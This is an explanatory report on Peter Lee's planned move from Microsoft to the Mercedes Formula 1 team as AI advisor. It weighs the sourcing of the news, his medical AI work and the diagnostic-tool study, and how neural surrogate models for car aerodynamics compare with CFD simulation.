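# Peter Lee's Move from Microsoft to the Mercedes Formula 1 Team as AI Advisor

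## What was announced, and what remains unconfirmed

Peter Lee, a computer scientist, spent 16 years at Microsoft, most recently as president of Microsoft Science, which covers the company's work in the physical, biological and medical fields. In an interview published on 12 October 2026, he told the business magazine Fortune that he plans to join the Mercedes Formula 1 team in a new role as AI advisor. *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team* (Herrera, 2026) listed four things Lee intends to work on there and called the move further proof that AI is reshaping the job market. The next day, the Pacific Northwest technology news site GeekWire published *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream* (Bishop, 2026), whose headline refers to Lee's old wish to go racing.

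Almost everything public about the job comes from Lee himself. As far as news reports show, Mercedes has not commented on it.

### The sport and the team

Formula 1 is the highest class of racing for open-wheel cars, which have a single seat and wheels outside the bodywork. In 2026 eleven teams ran two cars each in 23 races, called Grands Prix, between March and December. The teams compete in engineering as much as in racing, since each designs its own car within a common rulebook and keeps changing it through the season. Much of that work happens at a factory, where engineers simulate, test and build new parts. Mercedes' factory is in Brackley, England. At the circuit, a smaller group sets up the car, monitors its telemetry (live measurements from its sensors) and decides when to change tyres.

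The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which writes and enforces the rules, limits spending and testing as well as the shape of the car. A cost cap limits what a team may spend each year on the activities the rules cover. Aerodynamic testing restrictions limit each team's use of the wind tunnel and of computational fluid dynamics (CFD), computer simulation that divides the space around a car into small cells and solves flow equations in them. A rich team therefore cannot just buy more tests. This is one reason an AI advisor might appeal to a wealthy team, since a method that gets more out of each test or each pound is worth more when the rules limit both.

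Formula 1 has a drivers' championship and a constructors' championship, which ranks the teams. The first ten finishers in a Grand Prix score 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points. Six weekends in 2026 also had a sprint, a shorter race that gave 8 points to the winner and 1 to the driver in eighth. A team's total is the sum of the points its two cars score, whoever drives them. When Liam Lawson replaced Red Bull's injured Isack Hadjar for three races, the 14 points he scored counted for Red Bull, although he spent the rest of the year at another team.

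Mercedes won the 2026 constructors' championship, its ninth and its first since 2021, at the São Paulo Grand Prix on 8 November, where its lead over Ferrari reached 142 points, according to Wong (2026) in *F1 Team Principals congraulate Mercedes on 2026 Constructors' Championship win*. With three races left and at most 43 points available to a team in each, Ferrari could make up no more than 129. The final count was 736 to 545. Kimi Antonelli, in his second season, had won the drivers' title for Mercedes a week earlier in Mexico City, so the constructors' title completed the double, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Wolff hails Mercedes double team and driver titles* (2026). Antonelli won ten races and his teammate George Russell three.

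The engine does not explain all of this, because Mercedes also supplied the model it used to McLaren, Alpine and Williams, which finished on 484, 89 and 16 points. The rest of the difference must come from the chassis and its aerodynamics, reliability, the drivers, and how well each team ran its races. Much of what Lee says he will work on falls in these areas.

Mercedes won 11 of the first 15 races but only two of the last eight, while Max Verstappen won five of those eight for Red Bull. Lee's interview came out the day after the Singapore Grand Prix, the seventeenth race and Verstappen's second win in a row. The team Lee described joining was therefore far ahead on points but no longer the favorite at every race.

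There are no reports of Lee working for Mercedes during the 2026 season, so these results matter mainly as a baseline. A team that has just won both titles can hardly improve in the standings, so it will be hard to tell from the points table whether an AI advisor made a difference.

### What Lee said he will do

Lee's departure from Microsoft became public before his destination did. On 1 October, Stiffler (2026) reported for GeekWire, in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, that both men had announced that week they were leaving. GeekWire also reported that Lee had stepped aside as head of Microsoft Research earlier in the year to take the post he was now leaving. The Fortune interview followed eleven days after Stiffler's report and gave the few available details about the terms of his new job.

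The role is newly created, and Lee's exact title was still under discussion. The contract is expected to run for one year with an option for a second, but Herrera does not say whether the team or Lee holds that option. The article does not give a start date, a salary or Lee's last day at Microsoft, or say whether the job is full-time, whom he would report to, or whether he would move to England. On the published terms, "advisor" could mean anything from a senior post inside the engineering organisation to a consultant who flies in for meetings.

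Lee named four goals:

- He will use AI to tackle physics problems for the car, with airflow the obvious candidate, though the article names no particular problem.
- He will break down organisational barriers and data silos, which are stores of data that one department can use and others cannot easily find, read or combine with their own.
- He will build financial and predictive data models, of what exactly he has not said.
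- He will advise the team on how the sport's regulators might govern the use of AI.

The wording of these goals is Herrera's paraphrase, and the direct quotations from Lee cover only his love of racing and a comparison between Formula 1 and health care, so it would be unwise to read much into a single word such as "financial". Bishop gives a shorter list, which includes the physics, the predictive models and the regulators but omits the data silos, and describes the "newly created AI advisor role" in the same words as Fortune. The two reports therefore look more like repetitions of one account than independent ones.

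The list of goals is broad for one person with a one-year contract. It covers the design office, the computer systems, the finance department and the people who deal with the FIA. Lee may mean to set direction and leave others to do most of the building, but that is a guess, and the third goal has him building models. On regulation, he would advise Mercedes, a competitor with an interest in the outcome, about what the FIA might do, rather than advise the FIA itself.

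Lee gave Fortune a personal reason for wanting the job: "I have always wanted to be a racer." He said he had raced karts when he was young. His interest in racing is the best-supported part of the story because it was on record well before any job at Mercedes came up. According to halloftechnologie's *Out of Office* (2025), a repost of a November 2025 GeekWire profile, Lee had raced both karts and Formula Ford, an entry-level single-seater class, and had for a time been a licensed auto body technician. At the time of the profile, he was converting a 1968 Ford Mustang to electric power, which disgusted some fellow enthusiasts.

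Lee also told Fortune he was "in disbelief that they would think of me", which suggests that the team approached him. This is the only public hint of how the idea began.

### Who has confirmed it

Lee has confirmed his plan on the record. Fortune quotes nobody at Microsoft on his next job; in the article, the company only describes his old one. Mercedes "didn't immediately respond" to Fortune's request for comment, but little follows from that. The article went up at 4:38 p.m. in New York, which is 9:38 p.m. in Brackley, the day after a race in Singapore, so the press office could have missed the message.

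Within a day of the interview, other outlets made the news sound firmer than it was, although the move was still a plan and Lee had no settled title. On 13 October, the Swedish business site Dagens PS opened *AI ska jaga sekunder i Formel 1* (2026) by saying that Mercedes was recruiting a heavyweight from Microsoft, but the article later credits Fortune and says that Lee "plans" to join. The Dutch racing site GPheadline went further the same day with the headline *Mercedes strikt Microsoft-kopstuk Peter Lee voor cruciale AI-rol* (2026), which has Mercedes snapping up a Microsoft bigwig for a "crucial" AI role, as if the deal were done. Neither article should count as a second confirmation, because Dagens PS relies on Fortune and a headline is not a statement from the team.

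News searches through early December 2026 found no reports about Lee after 13 October, and no confirmation from Mercedes, final title or start date.

The team had a natural opportunity to mention Lee on 20 November, when team principal Toto Wolff and Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business, gave Yahoo Finance a joint interview about AI at Mercedes. Microsoft has been a partner of the team since January, when it announced the deal (Microsoft, 2026). *Toto Wolff Backs Human Instinct Over Data* (Scott, 2026) summarises their discussion of car design, the factory, personnel and race strategy, but does not mention Lee. This omission is only weak evidence, because Scott's piece is short and second-hand, and Wolff may not have wanted to discuss an unfinished hire, especially one from Microsoft while sitting beside Althoff.

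The silence could also mean that the appointment went through quietly. Teams don't have to issue a press release for every advisor, and Lee used LinkedIn to explain his previous job change, so the press could have missed a notice there or on the team's website.

The offer was probably real. Lee is a well-known executive, and he would have taken a foolish risk by describing the job to a national magazine, down to the length of the contract, if nobody had offered it to him. No report says that Mercedes has denied the offer. It is less clear whether he has signed. The four goals are Lee's account of what he will do, and Mercedes may have something narrower in mind.

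## Peter Lee's work at Microsoft and how far it carries over to racing

Lee has spent much of his recent career on medicine, and his official biographies list no work in motor racing or for a carmaker. His usefulness to Mercedes therefore depends on how well methods from hospitals and research laboratories suit a racing team.

### From Carnegie Mellon to Microsoft Science

Lee joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1987. According to Microsoft's biography of him, he was on the faculty until 2010 and headed the computer science department at some point. Before leaving academia, he also worked at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he set up a new technology office. The office built working systems in machine learning, data science and computational social science, which uses large data sets to study how people behave. He moved to Microsoft in 2010.

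His job there was largely to turn research into products. ITU's *Peter Lee*, an older profile from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists projects as varied as live translation in Skype, undersea data centres and chatbots. He went on to run Microsoft Healthcare and then Microsoft Research, the company's network of laboratories. It is not quite clear when he took over the laboratories, because GeekWire reported the appointment in 2020 but wrote in March 2026 that he had taken over in September 2022. A change of title or scope in 2022 would explain both dates. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD*, he oversaw nine laboratories and several teams developing new lines of business, of which health care was the largest.

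In March 2026 Lee became president of Microsoft Science, where his task was to speed up discovery with AI and other new technologies. Igor Tsyganskiy took over Microsoft Research from him while remaining the company's chief information security officer. Lee wrote on LinkedIn that the new post would "reduce my management responsibilities" and leave him as much time as possible for technical work. He planned to start with computer models of patients, populations and laboratories that could replace some real-world experiments. About six months later he announced that he was leaving. News reports through early December 2026 name no successor at Microsoft Science.

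An advisor's job suits someone who wants to manage fewer people. It is less suited to the plan to break down barriers between departments, because that is mostly management and is harder for a newcomer with no department of his own. Lee's closest experience to the regulatory part of the job is his public service. He sat on President Obama's Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity and has testified before committees of both houses of Congress.

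### InnerEye and the outlining of tumours

Herrera describes InnerEye more concretely than the other medical projects. It was meant to automate the outlining of tumours and healthy tissue before radiotherapy, which is slow to do by hand. Herrera does not specify Lee's role in it. Lee mostly ran large organisations at Microsoft, so he may have supported and directed the project more than he built it.

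Radiotherapy kills cancer cells with radiation that also harms the healthy tissue it crosses. Planning usually starts from a CT scan, a stack of X-ray cross-sections through the body. On one cross-section after another, a doctor outlines the tumour and the nearby organs that radiation could damage, called organs at risk, such as the spinal cord or a salivary gland. Planning software then searches for beam directions and strengths that give the tumour its prescribed dose and keep each organ below its limit. The software relies on these outlines, so if someone draws a gland in the wrong place, the gland gets the wrong dose however good the calculation is.

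Programs of this type trace tumours and organs with a neural network, which developers train on scans that experts have already outlined. The network calculates how likely each small cube of a scan is to belong to the tumour or to a particular organ, and training adjusts it until its results match the experts' outlines as closely as possible. It then labels every cube of a new patient's scan, and the edges of the labelled regions become outlines that a doctor can check and correct. *Deep Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT)*, a survey of industrial uses of the technique, describes InnerEye as a set of tools for automatically measuring three-dimensional scans, with uses in planning surgery as well as radiotherapy.

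Two studies of similar software, though not of InnerEye itself, give an idea of how well the approach works. In *Feasibility of Continual Deep Learning-Based Segmentation for Personalized Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, Kim, Chun and colleagues (2021) at the Yonsei Cancer Center in Seoul used outlines of 23 organs at risk from 100 patients with head and neck cancer to compare three methods. These were a conventionally trained network, a network that kept learning from further cases, and an older technique that warps an already outlined scan to fit a new one. The researchers measured the outlines and also ran a version of the Turing test, which checks whether people can tell a machine's work from a person's. Both networks beat the older technique, and the one that kept learning did best, especially on glands.

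Agreement with an expert's drawing is only a stand-in for the dose, which is what matters to the patient. *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy* came closer to measuring that. It used machine-drawn organs to plan treatment for head and neck cancer and reported only small differences in the doses to the tumour and healthy organs. It suggested that planners might be able to skip manual correction altogether, but the study was small and called for a larger one to confirm this.

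Some of this carries over to a car. A network that labels each small cube of a scan is fairly similar to one that predicts the air pressure in each small cell around a front wing. But outlining software learns from drawings by experts, who disagree about where a tumour ends. An airflow network learns from simulations and wind tunnel runs, and the team can check its predictions against the real car.

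### GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI built GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it), and released it in March 2023. Lee belonged to a Microsoft group that had early access to evaluate and experiment with it, and Herrera credits him with helping to identify its potential in medicine. Lee was hardly a neutral judge, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

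He published his assessment in *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond*, a book written with Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane, and in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the model's "benefits, limits, and risks". In a Microsoft podcast shortly before the book came out, he discussed why the new AI might be easier to bring into health care. According to Microsoft's summary of the episode, he starts his research from what will inevitably be true at some future point. That approach suits a laboratory with a ten-year horizon better than an advisor on a one-year contract.

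In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that AI had taken only three years to reach near-perfect scores on the US medical licensing exam and similar tests. They argued that these exams overstate what AI can do, because multiple-choice questions reward memory and provide all the facts at the start. They also reported a harder test, in which the program had to work out what to ask. GPT-4o, a later relative of the model Lee examined, diagnosed 49.3% of those cases correctly, far more than the doctors who took the same test.

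This may be the part of Lee's record closest to the Mercedes job. A racing team partnered with a large technology company will have access to plenty of general-purpose AI, and someone has to find out early which engineers can use it and where its answers are fabricated.

### A diagnostic tool from another division

The harder test comes from the work behind the diagnostic tool that Fortune mentions, which Microsoft said was four times as accurate as a group of doctors at a fraction of the cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) bases the test on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or program being tested sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file provides only the information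 requested. Another model scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would hardly change. Each visit costs a notional $300, and each test costs its price on a US hospital system's list.

The tool, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks the tests that best distinguish them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor the cost and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected the patient's antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering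 any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Orchestrator with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

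The accuracy claim matches these figures, but "a fraction of the cost" overstates the savings. The version that was cheaper than the doctors still cost about four-fifths as much as they did, and the most accurate version cost more than twice as much. Most of the accuracy came from OpenAI's o3, and the tool mainly lowered the cost of using it. A single panel with no budget limit raised o3's score by only about three points, which was not a statistically significant gain.

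The comparison with doctors is weaker than the numbers make it look, and Nori and colleagues concede most of the reasons. All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist. Each worked alone, without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The researchers banned searching because the published answers were online, but this took away tools that doctors normally have. The journal also picks its cases because they are hard and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the tool would find disease in healthy people.

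Other features of the test are sounder. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set. o3 also marked the answers and could have favoured its own diagnoses, so doctors at Microsoft marked the best system's answers on those 56 cases as well and largely agreed with o3's marks. The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%, below GPT-4o. The test supports a narrower claim than the headline, which is that these systems beat a generalist working alone from memory on rare and difficult cases. King and Nori call the tool a research demonstration and say it is not approved for clinical use.

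The tool was not Lee's work. It came from Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman, which started a consumer health effort at the end of 2024. Lee is not among the paper's 15 authors, and King and Nori do not name him among the colleagues they thank. Fortune attributes the tool only to Microsoft, but mentions it in an account of Lee's career, so a quick reader could easily take it for his. In November 2025 Suleyman's division formed a "superintelligence" team that was to begin with medical diagnosis, according to OECD's *Microsoft Launches Superintelligent Medical AI Initiative* (2025). The division has since worked with the Mayo Clinic on a medical model for use there first. Lee is a trustee of the Mayo Clinic, but no report connects him with that project.

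### Medicine and racing compared

Lee told Fortune that health care and Formula 1 both bring together highly trained people who must make quick, consequential decisions "with a deficit of information". His question is how to add AI so that it helps them without distracting them.

Race-day decisions resemble those in an emergency department. When a crash brings out the safety car, which slows the whole field, a team may have a few seconds to decide whether to call its driver in for new tyres. It doesn't know exactly how worn the old ones are, when racing will resume or what the other teams will do. Emergency staff also have to act before all the test results are in. In either setting, a long answer from an AI system, even a correct one, could arrive too late or distract someone from a more important screen.

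However, Lee's medical projects offer little evidence about decisions of this kind. The outlining software is used before treatment starts. Even the diagnostic tool, which was not Lee's, had no time limit, and the doctors it was compared with worked alone and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The diagnostic test is more like work at the factory, where the rules limit wind tunnel time and engineers must choose the most informative experiment. They also make that choice with too little information, but they don't have to make it in seconds.

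Feedback comes much faster in racing than in medicine. A lap takes about a minute and a half, and the team knows its race result by Sunday evening. A cancer patient may wait years to learn whether treatment worked, which is why the radiotherapy studies measured outlines and doses. But lap times can mislead, because they also depend on fuel load, tyre wear, wind and traffic, so a new part can look good on Friday for unrelated reasons. A team also can't see how its race would have gone if it had stopped a lap later, just as a doctor can't see how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment.

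Errors are also usually less serious in racing, where a bad tyre call loses points, than in medicine, where a missed tumour can kill a patient. Hospitals therefore need safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory approval before they rely on a program like the diagnostic tool. If the sport's rules allowed it, Mercedes could run a new strategy program in the background for a few races, compare its advice with what the strategists did, and start using it when they trusted it. Lee may welcome this freedom more than any other change. It doesn't extend to parts such as the brakes and suspension, whose failure at 300 km/h can kill the driver.

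The amount of data is harder to compare. Two cars covered in sensors produce far more measurements than most patients do, but a program that learns race strategy needs many races, and a single season has few. Data from old seasons is less useful because the cars change. Microsoft called the 2026 rules one of the most significant technical changes in the sport's modern history, and a model trained on the previous cars would have learned some patterns that no longer applied. Human anatomy stays the same from year to year, and the larger problem in medicine is that records are spread across many hospitals, in different formats and under privacy law. A network that keeps learning from new cases, like the one in the study by Kim and colleagues, would probably suit a racing team better than one trained once and never updated.

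The comparison with medicine is weakest when it comes to opponents. A tumour can become resistant to a drug, but it doesn't anticipate the doctor's decisions. If Mercedes brings a driver in early to get past a Ferrari on fresh tyres, Ferrari can see the car enter the pit lane and stop its own driver on the next lap. The best moment to stop therefore depends on what Ferrari will do, which depends partly on what Ferrari expects of Mercedes. A program trained on past races has learned how rivals behaved before it was in use, and they may adapt once they notice a pattern in its choices.

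Lee's record does include one failure caused by how people reacted to an AI system. Tay, a chatbot on the ITU's list of his projects, went live on Twitter in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day because users had deliberately got it to post abuse. Rival strategists have at least as much reason to look for weaknesses in any AI system Mercedes uses.

### How much of his work was physics

Lee's first goal at Mercedes is to apply AI to the physics of the car, and his experience in this area is broad but indirect. Microsoft Science covered the physical sciences, but the first subject he chose there was biomedical. His earlier responsibilities included quantum computing, which depends on physics at the smallest scales. Of the older projects that ITU lists, new computer chips and undersea data centres involved physics and engineering, and DNA data storage involved chemistry. Translation,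 computer vision, the chatbots and most of the medical work were not physics projects, although radiotherapy planning uses physics to calculate doses.

None of his listed projects dealt with the airflow around a vehicle. The nearest is probably the undersea data centre, where engineers use seawater to carry heat away from the machines, but Lee's part was to get the research project started, not to solve the flow equations. Mercedes already employs specialists in aerodynamics, so it hardly needs another. Lee has spent years putting machine-learning researchers to work on other people's scientific problems. His last subject at Microsoft, virtual patients, would also have been harder to build than a virtual car. Engineers have had the equations for airflow since the nineteenth century and struggle mainly with the amount of computation needed to solve them, but nobody has comparable equations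 for a patient.

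## Using AI on the physics of the car

Airflow is the most likely subject of Lee's first goal. It determines much of a Formula 1 car's speed, and engineers spend so much computing time on it that a faster way to predict it would be useful even if slightly less accurate.

### Downforce and drag

Air slows a car down, an effect called drag. On a racing car, it also presses the tyres onto the track, and this downforce gives them more grip. Unlike ballast, which would also load the tyres, downforce adds no mass for them to turn and stop, so a car with more of it can brake later and corner faster.

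Designers produce downforce by keeping the pressure above the car higher than the pressure below it. A racing wing works like an upside-down aircraft wing. The floor makes use of the road. Air speeds up in the narrow gap under the car and its pressure drops, so the higher pressure above pushes the car down. At the back of the floor, an upward slope called the diffuser gives the air room to slow down again, and a well-shaped diffuser draws more air through the gap.

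Most changes that add downforce also add drag, so designers look for the best trade-off. According to *F1 Aerodynamics*, a guide from Neural Concept, which sells AI design software to racing teams, the 2026 rules cut downforce by about 30% and drag by 55%. The rules replaced the shaped tunnels under the car with a flatter floor and a larger diffuser, and let the wings switch between a corner setting and a straight-line setting. The gains from any one part are small. The company estimates that dozens of simulations of a front wing might save two hundredths of a second a lap, or about 1.2 seconds over a 60-lap race.

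The problem is hard mainly because the parts of the car affect one another. The floor and rear wing work in the disturbed air, or wake, left by the front wing and front wheels. *Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by IBM Research and the Italian racing car maker Dallara, gives an example from an endurance racer. Changing a small lip at an opening above the front wheel reshapes the wheel's wake, which alters the air reaching the floor and strongly shifts the loads on unmodified parts. Parts also affect the air ahead of them, because pressure changes spread through the air in every direction.

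In 2026, Formula 1 teams competed to develop ways of pushing the air around the front tyres outwards, away from the floor. *The intriguing development battle that has emerged in 2026* (Hughes and Piola, 2026) links this contest to Antonelli losing his chance to win the British Grand Prix. A brake shield came off his Mercedes, interfered with the steering and the airflow, and forced him into the pits.

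### How engineers simulate the airflow

A CFD run starts from a digital model of the car's shape. Engineers place it in a virtual block of air, set the wind speed, and make the ground move and the wheels turn as they would on the track. They also choose the car's height, pitch, roll and steering angle, since air flows differently around a car diving under braking than around one at full speed on a straight.

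Software then divides the air into a mesh of cells, tiny near the wings and larger further away. A finer mesh captures more detail but takes longer to calculate. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) compares five open sets of vehicle simulations whose meshes range from about 15 million cells to more than 280 million.

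Next, a program called the solver finds the velocity and pressure of the air in every cell. It uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which for air at these speeds are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u

∇·u = 0

Here u is the air's velocity, p its pressure, ρ its density and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of air. The right side is the push from differences in pressure plus the friction from the air next to it. The second equation means that as much air leaves each cell as enters it. Nobody has a general formula for the solution, so the solver starts from a guess and keeps correcting it until the flows into and out of the cells balance and the forces on the car stop changing.

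Turbulence complicates this, because its smallest eddies are far smaller than the cells in any practical simulation. The usual shortcut, Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS), solves for the average flow and treats the eddies as if they made the air more viscous. A turbulence model estimates the added viscosity. Methods that require more computation calculate the larger eddies as they move and use a model only for the rest.

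Finally, the software adds up the forces. On each small patch of the car's surface, pressure pushes inwards and the rubbing of the air, called wall shear stress, pulls along the surface. Multiplying both by the area of the patch and summing over the whole car gives the total drag D and downforce L. Engineers usually express these as coefficients, which let them compare shapes at different speeds:

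Cd = D / (½ρV²A)

Cl = L / (½ρV²A)

V is the speed of the air and A is a reference area, often the car's area seen from the front. Thumiger and colleagues use an air density of 1.225 kg/m³ and a speed of 50 m/s (180 km/h), which gives ½ρV² a value of 1,531 newtons per square metre. The drag on a car whose drag coefficient times area was 1 m² would equal the weight of about 156 kg. At twice the speed, the drag would be four times as large.

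According to *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling* (2025), one detailed simulation of a road car can take hours or days on a large cluster and use thousands of core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). Thumiger and colleagues give thousands of core-hours for a racing car in one place and tens of thousands in another. At 5,000 core-hours, a cluster of 1,000 cores would need five hours to test one shape in one position. Neural Concept estimates that a Formula 1 team can complete tens of simulations a week, and the sport's rules would limit the number even if computing power were unlimited.

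### What a surrogate model predicts

To build a surrogate model, engineers train a neural network on simulations they have already run. The network then predicts the result directly from the car's shape, without running the solver. Its input is usually the car's surface as a mesh or point cloud, sometimes with the speed, ride height and steering angle.

Early surrogates mostly predicted a single number, such as the drag coefficient. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes a shift towards predicting whole fields, such as the pressure and shear stress at every point on the car's surface. Some models also predict the velocity of the air around the car. Fields are more useful to a designer because they show which part of the floor lost suction as well as the drop in the total. The total forces can still be calculated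 by summing the pressure and shear stress over the surface, as at the end of a CFD run.

Researchers measure the error on simulations they kept out of the training. For the surface pressure, a common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the simulated pressure at a point, ŷ the predicted pressure and ȳ the average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and giving the average pressure at every point scores 0. For drag and downforce, researchers usually quote the average error as a percentage.

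A designer choosing between parts cares less about these totals than about how the parts rank, so a surrogate's average error doesn't settle whether it is good enough for racing. A surrogate that overstates the downforce of every candidate wing by 2% still ranks them correctly, but one whose errors are only half a percent and vary randomly from wing to wing can hardly separate two wings that differ by a fifth of a percent.

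*HGPTrans* (2026), a study of drag prediction for road cars, tests how often its model correctly predicts which of two versions of a car has less drag. It supports using the model for early screening of saloons and SUVs, with full CFD for the final check. It also cites a benchmark on real vehicles in which surrogate models captured the broad differences between families of cars more reliably than the small differences within one family. This is a drawback for Formula 1, where nearly every candidate design differs only slightly from the previous week's car.

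Engineers could generate several hundred versions of a part, have the surrogate rank them, run CFD on the top ten or so, and send one or two to the wind tunnel. It would matter little if the surrogate ranked a good design fifth instead of first, because the design would still go through CFD, but a good design ranked two-hundredth would never be tested.

### Graph networks, transformers and neural operators

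Engineers don't need deep learning when a design has only a few adjustable dimensions. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) notes that older statistical methods, such as Kriging, which interpolates between tested designs, still work well when there are few variables and few simulations. These methods work poorly on complicated shapes, so engineers use neural networks for those.

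A graph network treats the mesh as points joined by links. At each step, every point updates its values using those of its neighbours. This suits an irregular mesh, but information travels only one link per step, so the network needs many steps or a shortcut before the front wing can affect the prediction at the rear. Averaging over neighbours reduces noise but can blur sharp changes in the flow.

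Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, can link any point directly to any other. In the basic version, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of points. Dallara's car has about 4.8 million points, or roughly 23 trillion pairs. A widely used design called Transolver avoids this by gathering the points into far fewer groups and comparing the groups, which loses some detail.

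Neural operators are designed to give answers that don't depend on the mesh. They learn a rule for turning one continuous quantity, the shape, into another, the pressure, so in principle engineers can train them on one mesh and use them on a finer one. The Fourier version does much of its calculation on a regular grid. When Thumiger and colleagues tried a model of this kind on the Dallara car, the grid produced a pattern of errors on a small front winglet.

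These types overlap. GIST, which IBM Research built for the Dallara study, is a transformer and a neural operator that works on a graph. It was designed to handle thin parts such as wings. Two points on opposite faces of a wing may be only millimetres apart, yet one is under high pressure and the other under low pressure. A network that measures closeness by straight-line distance tends to mix them up. GIST in effect uses random walks along the mesh instead, and treats two points as close if walks starting from each tend to reach the same places. A walk has to go round the edge of the wing to get from one face to the other, so the two faces count as far apart.

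Calculating this exactly for millions of points would be far too slow. *GIST* (Rigotti, Thumiger and Frick, 2026) uses random numbers to approximate it, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of points. The paper also proves a limit on how much the network's measure of closeness can change when the mesh changes. The code is public, so any team could train the network on its own simulations.

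Another approach builds the physics into the training. A physics-informed network is penalized when the velocities and pressures it predicts break the Navier–Stokes equations, so the equations supply some of the information that would otherwise come from simulations. *Computational Fluid Dynamics Optimization of F1 Front Wing* (2025) applies this method to a Formula 1 front wing and points out that purely data-driven models need large sets of simulations, which teams cannot freely produce.

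Thumiger and colleagues consider learning from data alone more practical for shapes as complicated as a whole racing car. IBM Research's *Where the frontiers of high-speed racing and computing meet* calls GIST a "physics-based" model, but GIST learns its physics from the simulations used to train it. It could still predict a pressure pattern that no real flow would produce.

### The test on a Dallara racing car

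The Dallara study is the published test closest to Formula 1 conditions. Dallara's engineers drew a simplified car of the LMP2 class, which races at Le Mans, and simulated each version in six combinations of height, tilt and steering. The 625 simulations therefore covered only about a hundred different shapes. The engineers checked each result against the loads they expected. IBM's researchers then trained GIST and three other networks and compared their predictions with CFD. One of the three, GAOT, combines a neural operator with a transformer.

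| Network | R² for surface pressure | Average error in drag | Average error in downforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-type neural operator | 0.968 | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Transolver | 0.980 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| GAOT | 0.983 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| GIST | 0.987 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

GIST did best on every measure, although it led GAOT by only about 0.3 percentage points on total forces. The comparison somewhat favours GIST, because GAOT ran short of memory and had to be trained on a thinned-out mesh. Researchers comparing their own model with others also have an incentive to tune their own more carefully.

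Before the test, Dallara set two limits for the error in predicted drag on each of the car's 20 parts. GIST met the looser limit, meant for trying out ideas, on every part. It met the stricter limit, meant for replacing CFD in some phases of design, on 18. Dallara keeps the actual limits confidential, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

The researchers then used GIST to choose the angle of the rear diffuser. Drag rose steadily as the angle increased, while downforce rose steeply at first and levelled off beyond about 1.5 to 2 degrees. The ratio of downforce to drag was highest between 1 and 2 degrees, matching the CFD results. GIST covered the whole range of angles in seconds on one graphics processor. IBM Research puts the time at about 10 seconds, compared with several hours for CFD.

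This was an easy problem for a surrogate. Only one dimension changed and the forces varied smoothly with it, so an engineer could probably have found the same angle by running CFD at five or six settings and drawing a curve through the results. The point at 4 degrees is more interesting, because the training data contained nothing near it, but one point is little evidence of how a surrogate handles unfamiliar shapes in general. The time saved also doesn't count the simulations needed to produce the training data. Even at 1,000 core-hours each, 625 simulations would take 625,000 core-hours. A team with a large archive of suitable simulations has already run them, but a team starting from nothing saves computing time only after the surrogate has replaced more simulations than it took to train.

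### Open data on wings and road cars

Dallara's data are private, so other researchers cannot check the results on the same car. *Airfoil2Vec* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Savarino and colleagues, 2026) provides an open alternative for wings alone, with 9,977 simulations of wing cross-sections that produce downforce, covering 907 shapes at 11 angles each. The whole set took only about 16,000 processor-hours, or 1.6 per simulation, because each simulation is two-dimensional and needs only 276,000 cells.

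Their surrogate takes the outline of the section and separate descriptions of its curvature and thickness, and predicts the pressure and velocity of the air around it orders of magnitude faster than CFD. They tested it on new angles, on new shapes from the same family, and on sections from outside the family, including some used in motorsport. But a Formula 1 wing has several closely stacked elements, and much of its effect comes from air spilling around its ends, which a two-dimensional simulation cannot show. The data are therefore better suited to comparing methods than to designing a front wing.

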